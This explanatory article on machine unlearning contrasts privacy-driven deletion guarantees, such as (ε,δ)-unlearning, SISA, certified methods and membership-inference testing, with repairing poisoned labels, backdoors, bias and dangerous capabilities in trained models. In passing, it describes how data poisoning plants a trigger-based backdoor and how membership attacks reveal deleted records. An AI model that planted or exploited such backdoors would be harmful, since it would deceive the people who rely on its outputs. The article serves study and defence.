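# Privacy deletion and harm removal: why machine unlearning needs different objectives

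## Why people want things removed from trained models

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model, such as an image classifier or the language model behind a chatbot, to remove something it learned. Much of the early work concerned privacy, where a person asks a company to delete their data after the company has already trained a model on it. Developers now also want to repair models that learned from wrongly labelled data, or to remove dangerous knowledge from language models. For the privacy case, researchers worked out a guarantee that the model afterwards behaves as though it had never been trained on the deleted data. Whether that guarantee helps with the other purposes depends on what training does to a model.

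### Memorising and generalising

Most of the models at issue are neural networks, which are layers of simple computing units joined by connections. Each connection has a number called its weight, and a large language model has billions of them. Together, the weights determine which output the network gives for which input. To set them, a training program feeds the network an example, such as a photo with the label "cat", compares the output with the label, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the output better. It then moves on to the next example, repeating the process millions of times or more. The finished model consists of these weights. The examples may still be stored somewhere, but the model does not look anything up in them.

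Suppose the training data contain one web page with a woman's phone number and a hundred thousand photos of cats. If the trained model can complete the sentence "her number is" with the right digits, it must have memorised them from that page, because they can't be worked out from the rest of the data. If the model also recognises a cat that appears in none of the photos, it has generalised. It has learned a pattern that many examples share and that holds for new ones, and no single photo is responsible.

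There is a way to put a number on the difference. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, use a score that the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman proposed in 2020. Train the model many times with an example x in the data and many times without it, and compare how often the two groups of models give x its recorded label:

memorisation score of x = P(recorded label, trained with x) − P(recorded label, trained without x)

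The phone number would score close to 1 and a typical cat photo close to 0. Unusual examples score high, and so do mislabelled ones. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of a cat photo labelled "chair". A model trained on this photo can reproduce the label, while a model that never saw it would not call that cat a chair. Deleting a low-scoring example changes little, since a model retrained without one typical cat photo will almost certainly still recognise the cat in it.

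### Why nobody can simply delete the record

An administrator can remove a phone number from a database by deleting the row that contains it. A neural network's weights have no such row, so nobody can cleanly locate one training example in them and cut it out. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) lists this first among its reasons why deleting information from a model differs from deleting data from a database.

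The cause is the step-by-step training procedure. Each example shifts the weights from wherever the earlier examples left them, so the page with the phone number also very slightly altered the effect of every example that came after it. Shrishak (2025) lists this among the main obstacles to erasure in *Effective implementation of data subjects’ rights*, an expert report for the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's national data protection authorities. Another obstacle is randomness. Training programs shuffle the data and draw it in random batches, so two runs on identical data can end with different weights. The web page therefore has no fixed contribution that one could calculate once and subtract. Existing methods can only estimate the influence of a single example, and Shrishak describes them as computationally demanding.

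The obvious remaining remedy is to remove the page from the training data and train a replacement model from scratch. Researchers call the examples to be removed the forget set, and the rest of the training data the retain set. The forget set cannot have influenced a model trained from scratch on the retain set, so many papers treat retraining as the gold standard.

Retraining is also slow and expensive. Bogen and colleagues write that the cost is often prohibitive for today's largest models, and that thousands of people might ask for deletion, with each request requiring another run. A developer can collect requests and serve them together, for example by retraining once a year, as *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) suggests, but then the people who asked first have to wait. Shrishak adds that the developer must still have the training data when the request arrives. Most technical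 research on unlearning aims to find a cheaper operation on the existing weights that produces a model close to the one retraining would have produced.

### The right to erasure

The legal pressure began with search engines. In 2014 the EU's highest court recognised a "right to be forgotten", and by October of that year Google had removed 171,183 links under the ruling. A link in a search index is a database entry, so Google could comply by deleting it.

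In *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (2015), Cao and Yang, two computer scientists at Columbia University, asked what should happen to everything a system has computed from data that is later deleted. They introduced the term "machine unlearning" and set the aim the field still uses, that after the removal a system should run "as if the data had never existed". Their method works for learning programs that depend on their training data only through a small number of sums. A simple spam filter, for instance, may need only the number of spam messages and the number of ordinary messages that contained each word. To make the filter forget a message, one subtracts it from the counts and recomputes the filter, which gives the same result as if the message had never been there. Cao and Yang reported that forgetting a sample this way took less than a second on Zozzle, a detector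 of malicious JavaScript, while retraining took more than a day. A large neural network cannot be updated this way because its weights come from a very long chain of steps, each depending on the last, rather than from a short list of sums.

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, entitles people to have an organisation delete their personal data without undue delay, in specified cases and with exceptions. Liu remarks that nobody had machine learning in mind when the right to be forgotten took shape. Researchers nevertheless read Article 17 as covering trained models as well as their training data, and it became the standard motivation in papers on unlearning. Bogen and colleagues caution that this reading is still debatable.

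### Whether the right reaches a trained model

The GDPR applies only to personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person, so Article 17 does not apply to a model whose weights contain none. In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the EDPB whether a finished model always falls outside the definition. The board answered that December, in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), that not every model does. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters and be retrievable through queries, so authorities have to judge case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting data about the people in the training set, or of obtaining it through ordinary queries, is insignificant, taking into account all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

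The European Data Protection Board wrote that when a developer has trained a model unlawfully, an authority may order the developer to erase part of the dataset, the whole dataset, or the model itself, if that is proportionate. People whose data the developer processed unlawfully can ask for deletion under Article 17 of the GDPR.

CNIL, France's data protection authority, gives more practical guidance in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026). It considers that large language models generally do contain personal data, and that rights such as erasure apply to them. It weighs each request against the cost of complying. If a public figure asks to be removed from a language model that correctly describes the functions of public figures, the developer may in principle refuse, because retraining is so expensive. But if a model built for insurers reveals the financial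 settlement of one person's claim, the developer must in principle offer a solution. CNIL regards retraining as the most effective solution. Where retraining would be disproportionate, it accepts output filters, which leave the model's weights unchanged, provided that the developer shows they are effective and hard to circumvent.

Not everyone accepts that cost can excuse a refusal. In *Models in the dark*, Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) contrast CNIL's position with that of the legal scholars Juliussen and colleagues, who argue that Article 17 gives people a legal basis for demanding full retraining because it is the only method with a proven guarantee. Grasshoff and colleagues conclude from their literature survey that developers cannot yet technically meet many of the GDPR's requirements for models.

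The EDPB addressed the matter again in two draft guidelines in July 2026. In *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), the board concedes that developers cannot currently delete personal data from a trained model easily. When a deployed system reveals especially sensitive data, such as information about someone's health, the board wants immediate measures such as stronger output filters, and wants developers to consider unlearning in the longer term. If unlearning algorithms come to "guarantee deletion of specific data from a model", they may replace filters or retraining. This wording suggests that the board does not think existing methods can guarantee deletion. The consultation on this draft ran until 30 October 2026. The other draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), updates the test for whether data are anonymous, which affects which models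 the right covers. Under the draft test, data are safely anonymous if nobody can isolate one person's record, link it with other data or infer facts about that person.

The right therefore applies to many trained models, particularly large language models, but what a developer must do for the person who invokes it can range from training a new model to adding a filter.

### Four other things people want gone

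Cao and Yang wanted to repair systems that had learned from bad data, as well as protect privacy. One member of their laboratory lent a laptop to a friend, who used it to search for the quiz show "Jeopardy!". The laptop's owner then kept receiving news about the show on his phone, even after deleting the search. Liu distinguishes revoking access to data, where somebody wants their data back, from correcting a model, where the developer wants it to behave better. Correction includes dealing with wrong labels, backdoors, bias and dangerous capabilities.

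When training data is wrongly labelled, the aim of removing it is to make the model give correct answers again. For example, an attacker can sign up as a crowdsourcing worker and deliberately mark harmless emails as spam. Cao and Yang cite a study in which mislabelling 3% of the training data was enough to reduce detection significantly. The operator of the spam filter wants ordinary mail to get through, including mail that resembles mislabelled examples nobody has found yet.

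A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants through the training data and that appears only when a certain trigger is present. Suppose an attacker slips a few hundred photos into a driving system's training data, all showing stop signs with a small yellow sticker but labelled as speed limits. The trained model reads ordinary stop signs correctly and passes its tests, but it misreads any stop sign with a sticker. Removing the backdoor means that the sticker no longer has any effect.

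Bias is harder to trace to particular records. Suppose a company trains a model to sort job applications using its own past decisions, and for years its managers turned down women more often than equally qualified men. Every record is an accurate account of a decision the managers made. The aim is for the model to treat equally qualified applicants equally, but it is far from clear which records to delete to achieve that. Deletion can even make matters worse. Shrishak warns that it tends to harm a model's performance on minority classes more than on others, and advises developers to check accuracy for subgroups afterwards.

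The remaining goal is to remove a dangerous capability, such as a language model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon, so that nobody can get that help from it. Developers test for this with question sets such as WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. A developer can leave a particular paper on designing new viruses out of the training data, but Bogen and colleagues point out that this kind of removal applies to discrete pieces of data. They note that a general understanding of how to synthesise a toxic molecule is a pattern that a model can assemble from many sources, most of them harmless on their own.

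Deleting the web page and retraining would give the woman with the phone number everything she asked for, as long as no other page carries the number. In the other cases, retraining may not be enough. If the operator of the spam filter has found only a hundred of a thousand false labels, a model retrained without those hundred satisfies the deletion guarantee but still learns from the other nine hundred. Anyone who orders or judges a removal needs to know what must be true of the model afterwards, and whether the deletion guarantee ensures it.

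## What the privacy guarantee promises and how it is checked

Two training runs on the same data can end with different weights, so there is no single retrained model whose weights an unlearned model must match. The guarantee therefore compares the probability distribution of models produced by unlearning with that of models produced by retraining without the forget set.

### Exact unlearning

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) gives the strictest version of the guarantee. If we train a model on data that include the web page with the woman's phone number, then unlearn the page, and repeat this many times with fresh random choices, we get a distribution of models. Training many times without the page gives another distribution. Unlearning is exact if the two are identical.

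Inspecting one finished model can't establish whether the privacy guarantee holds because, as Bourtoule and colleagues point out, even models trained on different data may end up with the same weights. The evidence has to come from the procedure, and their definition assumes an honest provider. The provider runs an algorithm that yields the right distribution of models if implemented correctly, and can explain to the user why it does.

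Retraining from scratch is such an algorithm. Their own scheme, SISA, makes retraining cheaper by limiting in advance how far the influence of one example can spread. The letters stand for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. A company with a million labelled photos could use it like this:

1. It splits the photos at random into 20 shards of 50,000, with each photo in one shard only.
2. It trains 20 separate models, one per shard, which never exchange updates.
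3. It divides each shard into 50 slices of 1,000 photos. It trains the shard's model on the first slice and saves the weights, then adds the second slice, trains further and saves again, until all 50 slices are in.
4. To classify a new photo, it lets the 20 models vote.

Suppose someone wants a company to delete a photo in slice 31 of shard 7. The company reloads the weights it saved for model 7 after slice 30 and continues training from there without the photo. The other nineteen models were not trained on the photo, so they can stay as they are.

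With K shards and L slices, a single request takes up to K(L + 1)/2 times less work than full retraining, or 510 times less in this example. That best case requires a lone request for a photo in the last slice. With the same numbers of shards and slices, Bourtoule and colleagues measured a speed-up of 4.63 times for eight requests on Purchase, a simple dataset, and 2.45 times for eighteen requests on SVHN, a set of house-number photos. The drop is expected, since eight requests scattered at random hit six or seven of the twenty shards on average. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

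On ImageNet, a much harder image collection, the speed-up for 39 requests was only 1.36 times, and top-5 accuracy (how often the right label is among the model's five highest-ranked labels) fell by 19.45 points. Each model was trained on a twentieth of the data, which is too little for a hard task. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced the drop to about two points. SISA must also be in place before training begins, so it can't be used to delete data from a language model that was trained without it.

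### Approximate unlearning, with two numbers

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, observe that exact unlearning is rarely attainable for large models and that most work accepts an approximation. The most common one is called (ε,δ)-unlearning. It consists of two inequalities:

Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ O] + δ

Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ O] + δ

D is the training data, S is the forget set, and D∖S is the retain set. A is the training algorithm, so A(D) is the original model and A(D∖S) is a model retrained without S. U is the unlearning procedure, which takes the original model, the forget set and the training data. O is any set of possible models, such as all those that can complete the woman's phone number. Pr is the probability that a run produces a model in O. Both inequalities must hold for every D, S and O.

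The number ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities. With ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.105, so neither probability may exceed the other by more than about 10.5%. The guarantee also allows a small extra difference, δ (delta), often one in a hundred thousand. If 2% of retrained models would make a certain statement about the woman, at most about 2.2% of unlearned models may make it. If no retrained model could produce her phone number, an unlearned model may produce it with probability at most δ.

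Suppose someone thinks a model is equally likely to have been unlearned or retrained, and then inspects it. If δ is zero, they can become at most about 52.5% sure of either answer when ε is 0.1, and at most about 73% sure when ε is 1. When ε and δ are both zero, unlearned and retrained models have identical distributions, and the unlearning is exact.

Suppose that S contains an ordinary photo of a cat and that 95% of retrained models would recognise the cat anyway, having learned from other photos. By the second inequality, at least 86% of unlearned models must then recognise it too. Triantafillou and colleagues stress that unlearning in this sense removes only the additional knowledge that the model has because it trained on S. A procedure that makes the model fail on everything in S therefore breaks the guarantee, as does one that removes nothing.

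### What certified methods can do

A method is certified if someone has proved that it satisfies both inequalities. Most certified methods shift the weights towards where retraining would have put them and add enough random noise to mask the remaining difference.

*Less Noise, Same Certificate* (Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal, 2026) argues that many unlearning methods add more noise than they need. These methods borrow a calculation from differential privacy, an older theory of data protection, that allows for the worst possible dataset. Unlearning only has to hide the deleted data, so the noise can depend on the data that remains. For example, if salaries can range from zero to a million euros, deleting one person from the worst possible dataset moves the published median salary by hundreds of thousands of euros. But if the remaining salaries are clustered around 40,000 euros, deleting one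 person moves the median by a few euros, and noise of roughly that size is enough.

For simple models the first move is easy as well. Training tries to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are. In logistic regression and similar models the loss is convex, which means that, plotted against the weights, it forms a single bowl, and training ends at the bottom. Deleting a few examples shifts the bowl slightly. One can then estimate the new lowest point from the slope and the curvature at the old one. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives this update, which Guo and colleagues proposed in 2020, as

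new weights = w* − H⁻¹ ∇F(w*)

Here w* stands for the old weights, ∇F(w*) for the slope of the retain set's loss at those weights, and H for the table of the loss's curvatures. Multiplying by the inverse of H turns the slope into a distance to the minimum, because for a given slope, the minimum is closer when the curvature is higher.

A neural network's loss has many valleys, and retraining may end in a different one from the original training. *SoK* (2026), a survey, identifies this as a key barrier to certifying modern networks. Much recent theory covers only losses with a single, bowl-shaped valley. *Variance-Reduced (ε, δ)-Unlearning using Forget Set Gradients* (Van Waerebeke, Lorenzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster certified method that learns from the forget set as well as the retain set, but it assumes a strongly convex loss and a model exactly at the optimum. *On Optimization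 Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) uses regression with a linear model as its working example. According to *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025), similar proofs should cover some other losses, provided that the lowest point stays in the same valley after the deletion and that the valley is bowl-shaped.

*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) requires no assumptions about the loss. Its main method first shrinks the weights if their overall size exceeds a set limit. It then trains on the retain set alone, capping the size of each update and adding random noise after every step. Each noisy step further obscures the forget set's remaining influence. Once the proof's conditions are met, the developer stops adding noise and trains normally to restore the model's performance.

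They tested this with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, deleting a random tenth of the data. One network had about 4,000 weights, and the other, which sorted the small photos in CIFAR-10 into ten classes, had 20,000. The noise drove accuracy on CIFAR-10 almost to zero, but it recovered quickly. The network needed 10 passes through the data to reach 40% accuracy and 23 to reach 50%, while retraining from scratch needed 18 and 30. The saving was smaller when they unlearned only the last layers of a larger network whose other layers had been trained on public data. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, unlearning took 32 passes and retraining took 34.

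Noise harms larger networks more because it is added to every weight. The overall size of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights, so a network with a hundred times as many weights receives ten times as much noise. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, applied the method to ViT-Tiny, a small image model. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20% and had not recovered after 300 further training steps. They propose dividing the weights into blocks and adding noise to one block at a time. This prevents much of the collapse, but the version they test needs a bound on the distance between the original and the retrained model. Without retraining, a developer can only estimate that distance, so the certificate is only as reliable as the estimate.

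Dolgova and Stich also explain why a procedure with a worst-case certificate cannot be faster than retraining. Suppose a procedure guarantees indistinguishable results from any starting weights and turns the original model into a good unlearned model in a tenth of the time that retraining takes. The guarantee implies that the same procedure would produce an about equally good model from random weights, just as quickly. But that would be retraining from scratch in a tenth of the time it needs, which is a contradiction. A certificate for a procedure faster than retraining therefore has to rely on the original model already being close to the retrained one.

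A certificate also does not mean that the model performs well. Both of these papers compare the unlearned model with a retrained model that has gone through the same noisy procedure. If the noise ruins both models equally, they are indistinguishable and the certificate holds. The experiments all use models far smaller than a language model with billions of weights.

### Training history and the limits of cheap methods

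Developers of language models mostly use methods that need less compute but have no certificate. Many of these methods compute their updates from the forget set alone, and *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He et al., 2025) calls them local. The simplest is gradient ascent, which reverses training by shifting the weights in the direction that makes the model's output on S worse.

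Language models learn in stages, first from web text and later from sets of instructions, worked problems or safety examples. Yu and colleagues asked whether a local method can reach retrain equivalence whatever the order of the stages, and proved for a simple linear model that it can't. Train one model on dataset A and then on B, and another on B and then on A. Their weights end up slightly different. Gradient ascent on the same forget set then enlarges the difference:

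Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀

Δ₀ is the difference between the two sets of weights before unlearning, and Δₜ is the difference after t steps. I leaves the difference unchanged, and M is what each step adds, which depends on the step size and the forget set. If each step multiplies part of the difference by 1.1, that part is about 117 times as large after 50 steps. At most one of the two models can then be close to the retrained model. Giving each model its own target by retraining it in its own order would not help for long, because the two targets stay a fixed distance apart while the unlearned models keep separating.

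Fifty steps of gradient ascent may wreck a language model regardless of training order, so the practical question is whether the order matters in the first few steps. Yu and colleagues trained five Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion weights, on four datasets: instructions, facts about invented authors, school mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests. They placed the refusals first, second, third or last, then applied three local methods to make the model unlearn them.

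The order in which a model learned the material strongly affected unlearning. In the 8-billion-weight Llama model, gradient ascent reduced the average log probability of a refusal by 14.9 when the model had learned the refusals first and by 2.9 when it had learned them last. Recently learned material was the slowest to unlearn in all but one combination of model and method. The order also affected side effects. In the larger models, the change in mathematics scores differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders.

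A smaller experiment tested whether unlearning one wording of an unsafe answer also suppressed another. The researchers taught a model two differently worded unsafe answers to each of 40 prompts, then made it unlearn one wording. The other wording also became unlikely in two of six training orders, but survived in the remaining four.

The paper's title is broader than its result, which does not cover methods that use the retain set, methods that prepare for unlearning during training, such as SISA, or certified procedures. Yu and colleagues conclude that no local method that ignores the training history can guarantee retrain equivalence. This seriously limits a developer who has only someone else's model and the forget set. A developer who trained the model and still has the data can get around the limit, though doing so has drawbacks.

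### Membership inference and forgetting too much

An unlearning method that has no proof behind it has to be tested, and the usual privacy test is a membership inference attack, which tries to tell whether a given example was in a model's training data. This can matter even if the model never reveals the example itself. If a hospital trained a model on the records of patients with HIV, learning that a man's record was among them reveals his diagnosis.

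In the simplest attack, the attacker feeds in the record and guesses "member" if the model's error is unusually low, because models tend to do better on examples they trained on. Stronger attacks compare the model's behaviour with that of reference models, which help the attacker estimate how well a model would handle the record without having trained on it.

According to *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh A.P., 2026), after a deletion the attacker now wants to know whether the record was removed. An attacker who confirms the removal learns that the record was once in the data and that the person asked for it to be removed.

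Under this guarantee, forgetting too much is a privacy failure. Suppose that a retrained model would misclassify 5% of ordinary cat photos, and that the unlearned model misclassifies every deleted one. An attacker who sees an otherwise excellent model fail badly on a clear photo of a cat has good reason to think that the photo was deleted. The unlearned model's error on the forget set should therefore match the retrained model's. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) uses this as its criterion for user privacy and adapts LiRA, one of the strongest membership attacks, to test for it.

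Tiwary and colleagues compared eleven unlearning methods for language models on questions about invented authors. Four methods passed the test for forgetting but clearly failed the test for leakage, meaning that the models' answers about deleted data looked abnormal to an attacker. Yoon and colleagues similarly criticize benchmarks that reward low scores on the forget set. A model that refuses every question scores very well on forgetting, even though a retrained model would often give a partly correct or at least sensible answer.

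A good score on a membership test is also limited evidence, because it rules out only the attack the tester tried. An attacker who kept a copy of the model from before the deletion can compare it with the new one, and Heinzler and colleagues cite several attacks that use the differences to recover information about deleted or retained data. This matters most for models with public weights, since the developer cannot recall the old copies.

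The woman with the phone number may want evidence that the company did what she asked. Tiwary and colleagues suggest that the company, which has both the original model and the unlearned one, measure how much less probable her data are under the unlearned model. It would then show that the drop is large for deleted data and small for everything else. If the drop is too small to show, further training enlarges it. To keep outsiders from noticing the drop, their system drafts answers with the original model and uses the unlearned one to reject drafts that draw on deleted data. None of the eleven methods passed all four of their tests alone, but most came much closer with this addition. However, the model that learned the woman's number stays in service behind a filter, and the company has trained the unlearned model to do well on the measurement it shows her, so it is hard to see why she should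 accept that as proof of deletion.

### SCRUB and its rewinding step

Kurmanji and colleagues also propose an unlearning method, SCRUB. It has no certificate, but it includes a practical way to aim for the right amount of forgetting. SCRUB starts with two copies of the trained model, called the teacher and the student. The teacher keeps the original weights, while training changes the student's.

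To compare the two copies on an example x, SCRUB takes the probabilities that each assigns to the possible labels and computes their Kullback–Leibler divergence, written d(x) here. It is zero if the probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. If the teacher gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 10%, while the student gives each 50%, d(x) is about 0.37. Training adjusts the student's weights to make this sum small:

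α · (average d over the retain set) + γ · (average loss on the retain set) − (average d over the forget set)

The α term keeps the student's answers close to the teacher's on the retain set, and the γ term rewards correct labels on the same data. The last term is subtracted, so the sum falls as the student's answers on the forget set move away from the teacher's. The developer sets α and γ to balance the three terms. Kurmanji and colleagues first tried the last term alone and found that it also damaged the student's performance on the retain set.

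Training was unstable when SCRUB pursued both objectives at once, so it alternates between a pass over the forget set, which makes the copies' outputs diverge, and a pass over the retain set, which restores performance on the retained data. It ends with a few extra passes over the retain set.

SCRUB pushes the error on the forget set as high as it can. Kurmanji and colleagues want that for some purposes, such as removing a bias, but it is too high for privacy. The right level is the error that a model retrained without the forget set would have on it. Since unlearning is meant to avoid retraining, they estimate this level. The developer collects new examples of the same kind as those in the forget set. If the forget set contains only cats, these are cat photos that the model never trained on. The developer then runs SCRUB to the end, saving the student after every round, and takes the final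 student's error on the new examples as the target. Finally, the developer picks the saved version whose error on the forget set is closest to the target.

Suppose the final student gets 12% of the new cat photos wrong, and the saved versions got 1%, 5%, 11%, 30% and 60% of the deleted photos wrong. The developer would keep the third version, because its 11% is closest to 12%. The reasoning is that the final student has forgotten the deleted photos as thoroughly as possible, so whatever it still gets right about new cats must come from generalising from the retain set. A retrained model, which would never have seen the deleted photos, would do about as well on them as the final student does on the new ones.

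Kurmanji and colleagues report that rewinding greatly improved the defence against membership inference. However, this method depends on the final student being a good proxy for a retrained model. If the forgetting passes have also damaged the student's general ability to recognise cats, the target error will be too high. Rewinding also matches only the average error on S. A retrained model would get the typical photos in S right and the odd ones wrong, but a rewound model with the same average error may make mistakes on different photos, which an attacker who tests one photo at a time could exploit.

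### The risk of keeping the forget set

Like most unlearning methods, SCRUB needs the forget set, so a company that receives a deletion request must keep the data until it has finished unlearning. Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* that this can take months when the company handles requests in batches. During that time, someone could break into the stored data or extract the person's data from the model, and both risks accumulate as the wait goes on.

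Their method, RELOAD, lets the company delete the data immediately. At the end of training, the company saves the gradient of the loss over the whole dataset, which shows how a small change to each weight would affect the total loss. Because the total loss is a sum over examples, the company can later compute the same gradient for the retain set and subtract it from the saved one to get the gradient of the forget set, without needing the deleted data. RELOAD uses the result for a single step of gradient ascent, resets the weights that seem most closely tied to the deleted data, and trains on the retain set to restore performance. Saving the gradient carries some risk, since other researchers have reconstructed training examples from gradients. Newatia and colleagues consider this difficult for a sum over a whole dataset, but they don't claim it is impossible.

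A developer doesn't need this privacy guarantee to deal with photos of stop signs with yellow stickers that an attacker planted in the training data. Storing those photos harms nobody, and the developer should probably keep them because they are the best material for testing whether the sticker still affects the model.

### What the guarantee takes for granted

The definitions fit the case of the woman with the phone number well. She knows which page she wants removed, and because the data are about her, she decides what goes in the forget set. Everyone else's data may stay. A retrained model learns only from data the company is entitled to use, so nobody can object on her behalf to what it can do. The adversary in her case is someone who wants to find out whether her data were in the training set.

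None of these points holds for the spam filter whose operator has found only some of the false labels. No owner has supplied a complete list. The missed labels are in the retain set, so the guarantee treats what the filter learned from them as legitimate. The second inequality even requires an unlearned filter to keep making the mistakes a retrained filter would make, about as often. The person who planted the labels has no use for a membership test, because they already know which examples are false.

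Bourtoule and colleagues did not address poisoned data because they considered their guarantee far stricter than what repairing a poisoned model requires. This is true only if the forget set contains all of the poisoned data.

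## Choosing what the repaired model is compared with

The operator of the spam filter has found a hundred of a thousand false labels. Before picking a method, the operator has to settle what the repaired filter should be like, which comes down to four questions:

1. What should go: the listed examples, a whole behaviour, or whatever a policy forbids?
2. Which reference model, real or hypothetical, should the repaired model match?
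3. Should its error on the forget set match the reference model's error, or be as high as possible?
4. Who is the opponent, and what access do they have?

Adopting the privacy guarantee settles all four questions. The answers are the listed examples, a model retrained without them, a matching error, and someone who runs membership tests. The other goals require answering these questions separately.

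### Listed examples or a whole behaviour

The memorisation score shows how much training on an example helps a model reproduce that same example. To describe the effect on other examples, Triantafillou and colleagues use cross-influence, a score that Kulynych and colleagues defined in 2025. For two different training examples x and z,

cross-influence of x on z = P(recorded label of z, trained with x) − P(recorded label of z, trained without x)

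Suppose the training data contain only two photos of a rare bird. If 90% of models trained on both photos label the second one correctly, but only 60% of models trained without the first photo do, the first photo's cross-influence on the second is 0.3. The page with the woman's phone number has a high memorisation score but almost no cross-influence, since it doesn't help the model predict anyone else's number.

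The effect of retraining without the forget set S depends on S's memorisation and cross-influence scores. If both are low, the retrained model is practically the same as the original. If memorisation is high and cross-influence is low, as with the phone number, the retrained model fails on S and nothing else changes. If both are high, as with the bird photo, the retrained model also does worse on examples outside S.

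Both scores measure the effect of removing a single example, so they can miss the combined effect of many. Suppose an attacker planted 300 photos of stop signs with yellow stickers, all labelled as speed limits. Leaving out any one of them makes almost no difference, because the model learns the same thing from the other 299. Each photo therefore scores close to zero on both measures, even though the 300 together are the only reason the backdoor exists.

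Triantafillou and colleagues therefore separate two goals. Untraining removes only the influence of the examples in S. Concept-level unlearning, which they call simply "unlearning", removes the whole behaviour that S exemplifies. Let B be the full harmful set, meaning every training example that teaches the behaviour, of which S may be only a part. In the notation of (ε,δ)-unlearning:

untraining: U(A(D), S, D) should be indistinguishable from A(D∖S)

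concept-level unlearning: U(A(D), S, D) should be indistinguishable from A(D∖B)

The procedure U receives the same inputs in both cases, and only the target differs. For the spam filter, D∖S still contains 900 false labels, while D∖B contains none. A procedure that matches one target exactly can't match the other, unless the 900 labels don't affect the filter.

Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a model that recognises shapes and a forget set of one star and two circles. After untraining, the model still recognises the two circles because many other circles remain in the data, but it fails on the star because few other stars remain. After concept-level unlearning of "circle or star", it does no better on any circle or star than a model trained without either shape.

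The two goals coincide when S contains all of B. This happens in class unlearning, a common laboratory task in which the forget set is every training photo with a certain label. Class unlearning therefore doesn't test how well a method works when S is missing part of B.

When the list is incomplete, S doesn't determine B. If the hundred false labels the operator found are all on newsletters, the behaviour to remove could be "treats this company's newsletter as spam", "treats newsletters as spam" or "treats ordinary mail as spam". Unless someone chooses one, which behaviour is removed will depend on how the unlearning method generalises.

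The comparison is hardest to choose when a policy defines what to remove. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model told to forget how to make bombs should lose only step-by-step instructions or also the chemistry behind them. They raise the same problem with "forget Stephen King", which could cover the facts of his life, his novels, or other people's film adaptations. Developers cannot settle these questions by inspecting the training data, because the boundary depends on what they are willing to let the model say.

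A developer who is unsure what belongs in the forget set may do harm by including everything that looks relevant. *Confess What You Know* (2026) found that language models retained memorised material that was left out of the set. But adding material the model had never seen erased nothing during gradient ascent, and it caused most of the damage to performance on the retain set.

Forget sets of unseen material are nevertheless normal in safety work, where researchers typically start from someone else's language model and don't know what it was trained on. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that these researchers' forget sets may not be part of the training data. In that case, removing the forget set S from the training data D leaves D unchanged (D∖S = D), so untraining requires no change to the model. The forget set can then only describe the behaviour to be removed.

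### The case of differential privacy

Untraining and concept-level unlearning come apart most sharply in a model trained with differential privacy. This is a way of training that limits, in advance, how much any single record can affect the result. With the setting ε, adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. (A common variant also allows a small extra difference δ, left out here.)

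Suppose a company trained its model this way with ε = 0.1, and one person asks for deletion. The company can leave the model unchanged because it already satisfies both inequalities of the unlearning definition for that person's record. Training without the record would have produced almost the same model. Bogen and colleagues report that some experts consider this enough to protect the person's privacy, even though the record was in the training data.

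Now suppose that thousands of records in the same dataset taught the model to help with a dangerous procedure. Differential privacy allows this because the behaviour doesn't depend on any one record. It has to permit such learning, or the model would learn nothing useful either. The unchanged model passes the deletion test for each of those records, yet it keeps the whole behaviour. Concept-level unlearning would have to change the model a great deal to remove that behaviour.

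The guarantee also weakens as the number of deleted records grows. Triantafillou and colleagues give the standard bound for k records, which is kε. Starting from ε = 0.1, it develops like this:

| Records deleted | kε | Largest allowed ratio between the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 10 | about 22,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | about 3 × 10⁴³ |

The bound in the last line is too weak to be useful in practice. It allows a behaviour that would appear in one in 10⁴³ models trained without the thousand records to appear in every model trained with them. This may not happen, since kε is only an upper limit, but the company can no longer rely on the theorem to rule it out and has to examine the model itself.

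The table also shows that differential privacy helps when an attacker plants only a few photos. If 1% of clean models would misread a stop sign with a sticker on it, ten planted photos can raise that to at most 2.7% at this setting. With 300 photos, the guarantee gives no meaningful limit, because it multiplies the 1% by e³⁰, which is about ten trillion.

### Reference models that nobody can build

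Retraining a large language model to obtain a reference is usually too expensive. Yoon and colleagues argue that the retrained model is still the reference despite the cost, and that developers should use the best available stand-in and say what it fails to capture. If the unwanted data entered during a late stage of training, developers can repeat only that stage without the data. They can also retrain a smaller model or use the last version saved before the data was added.

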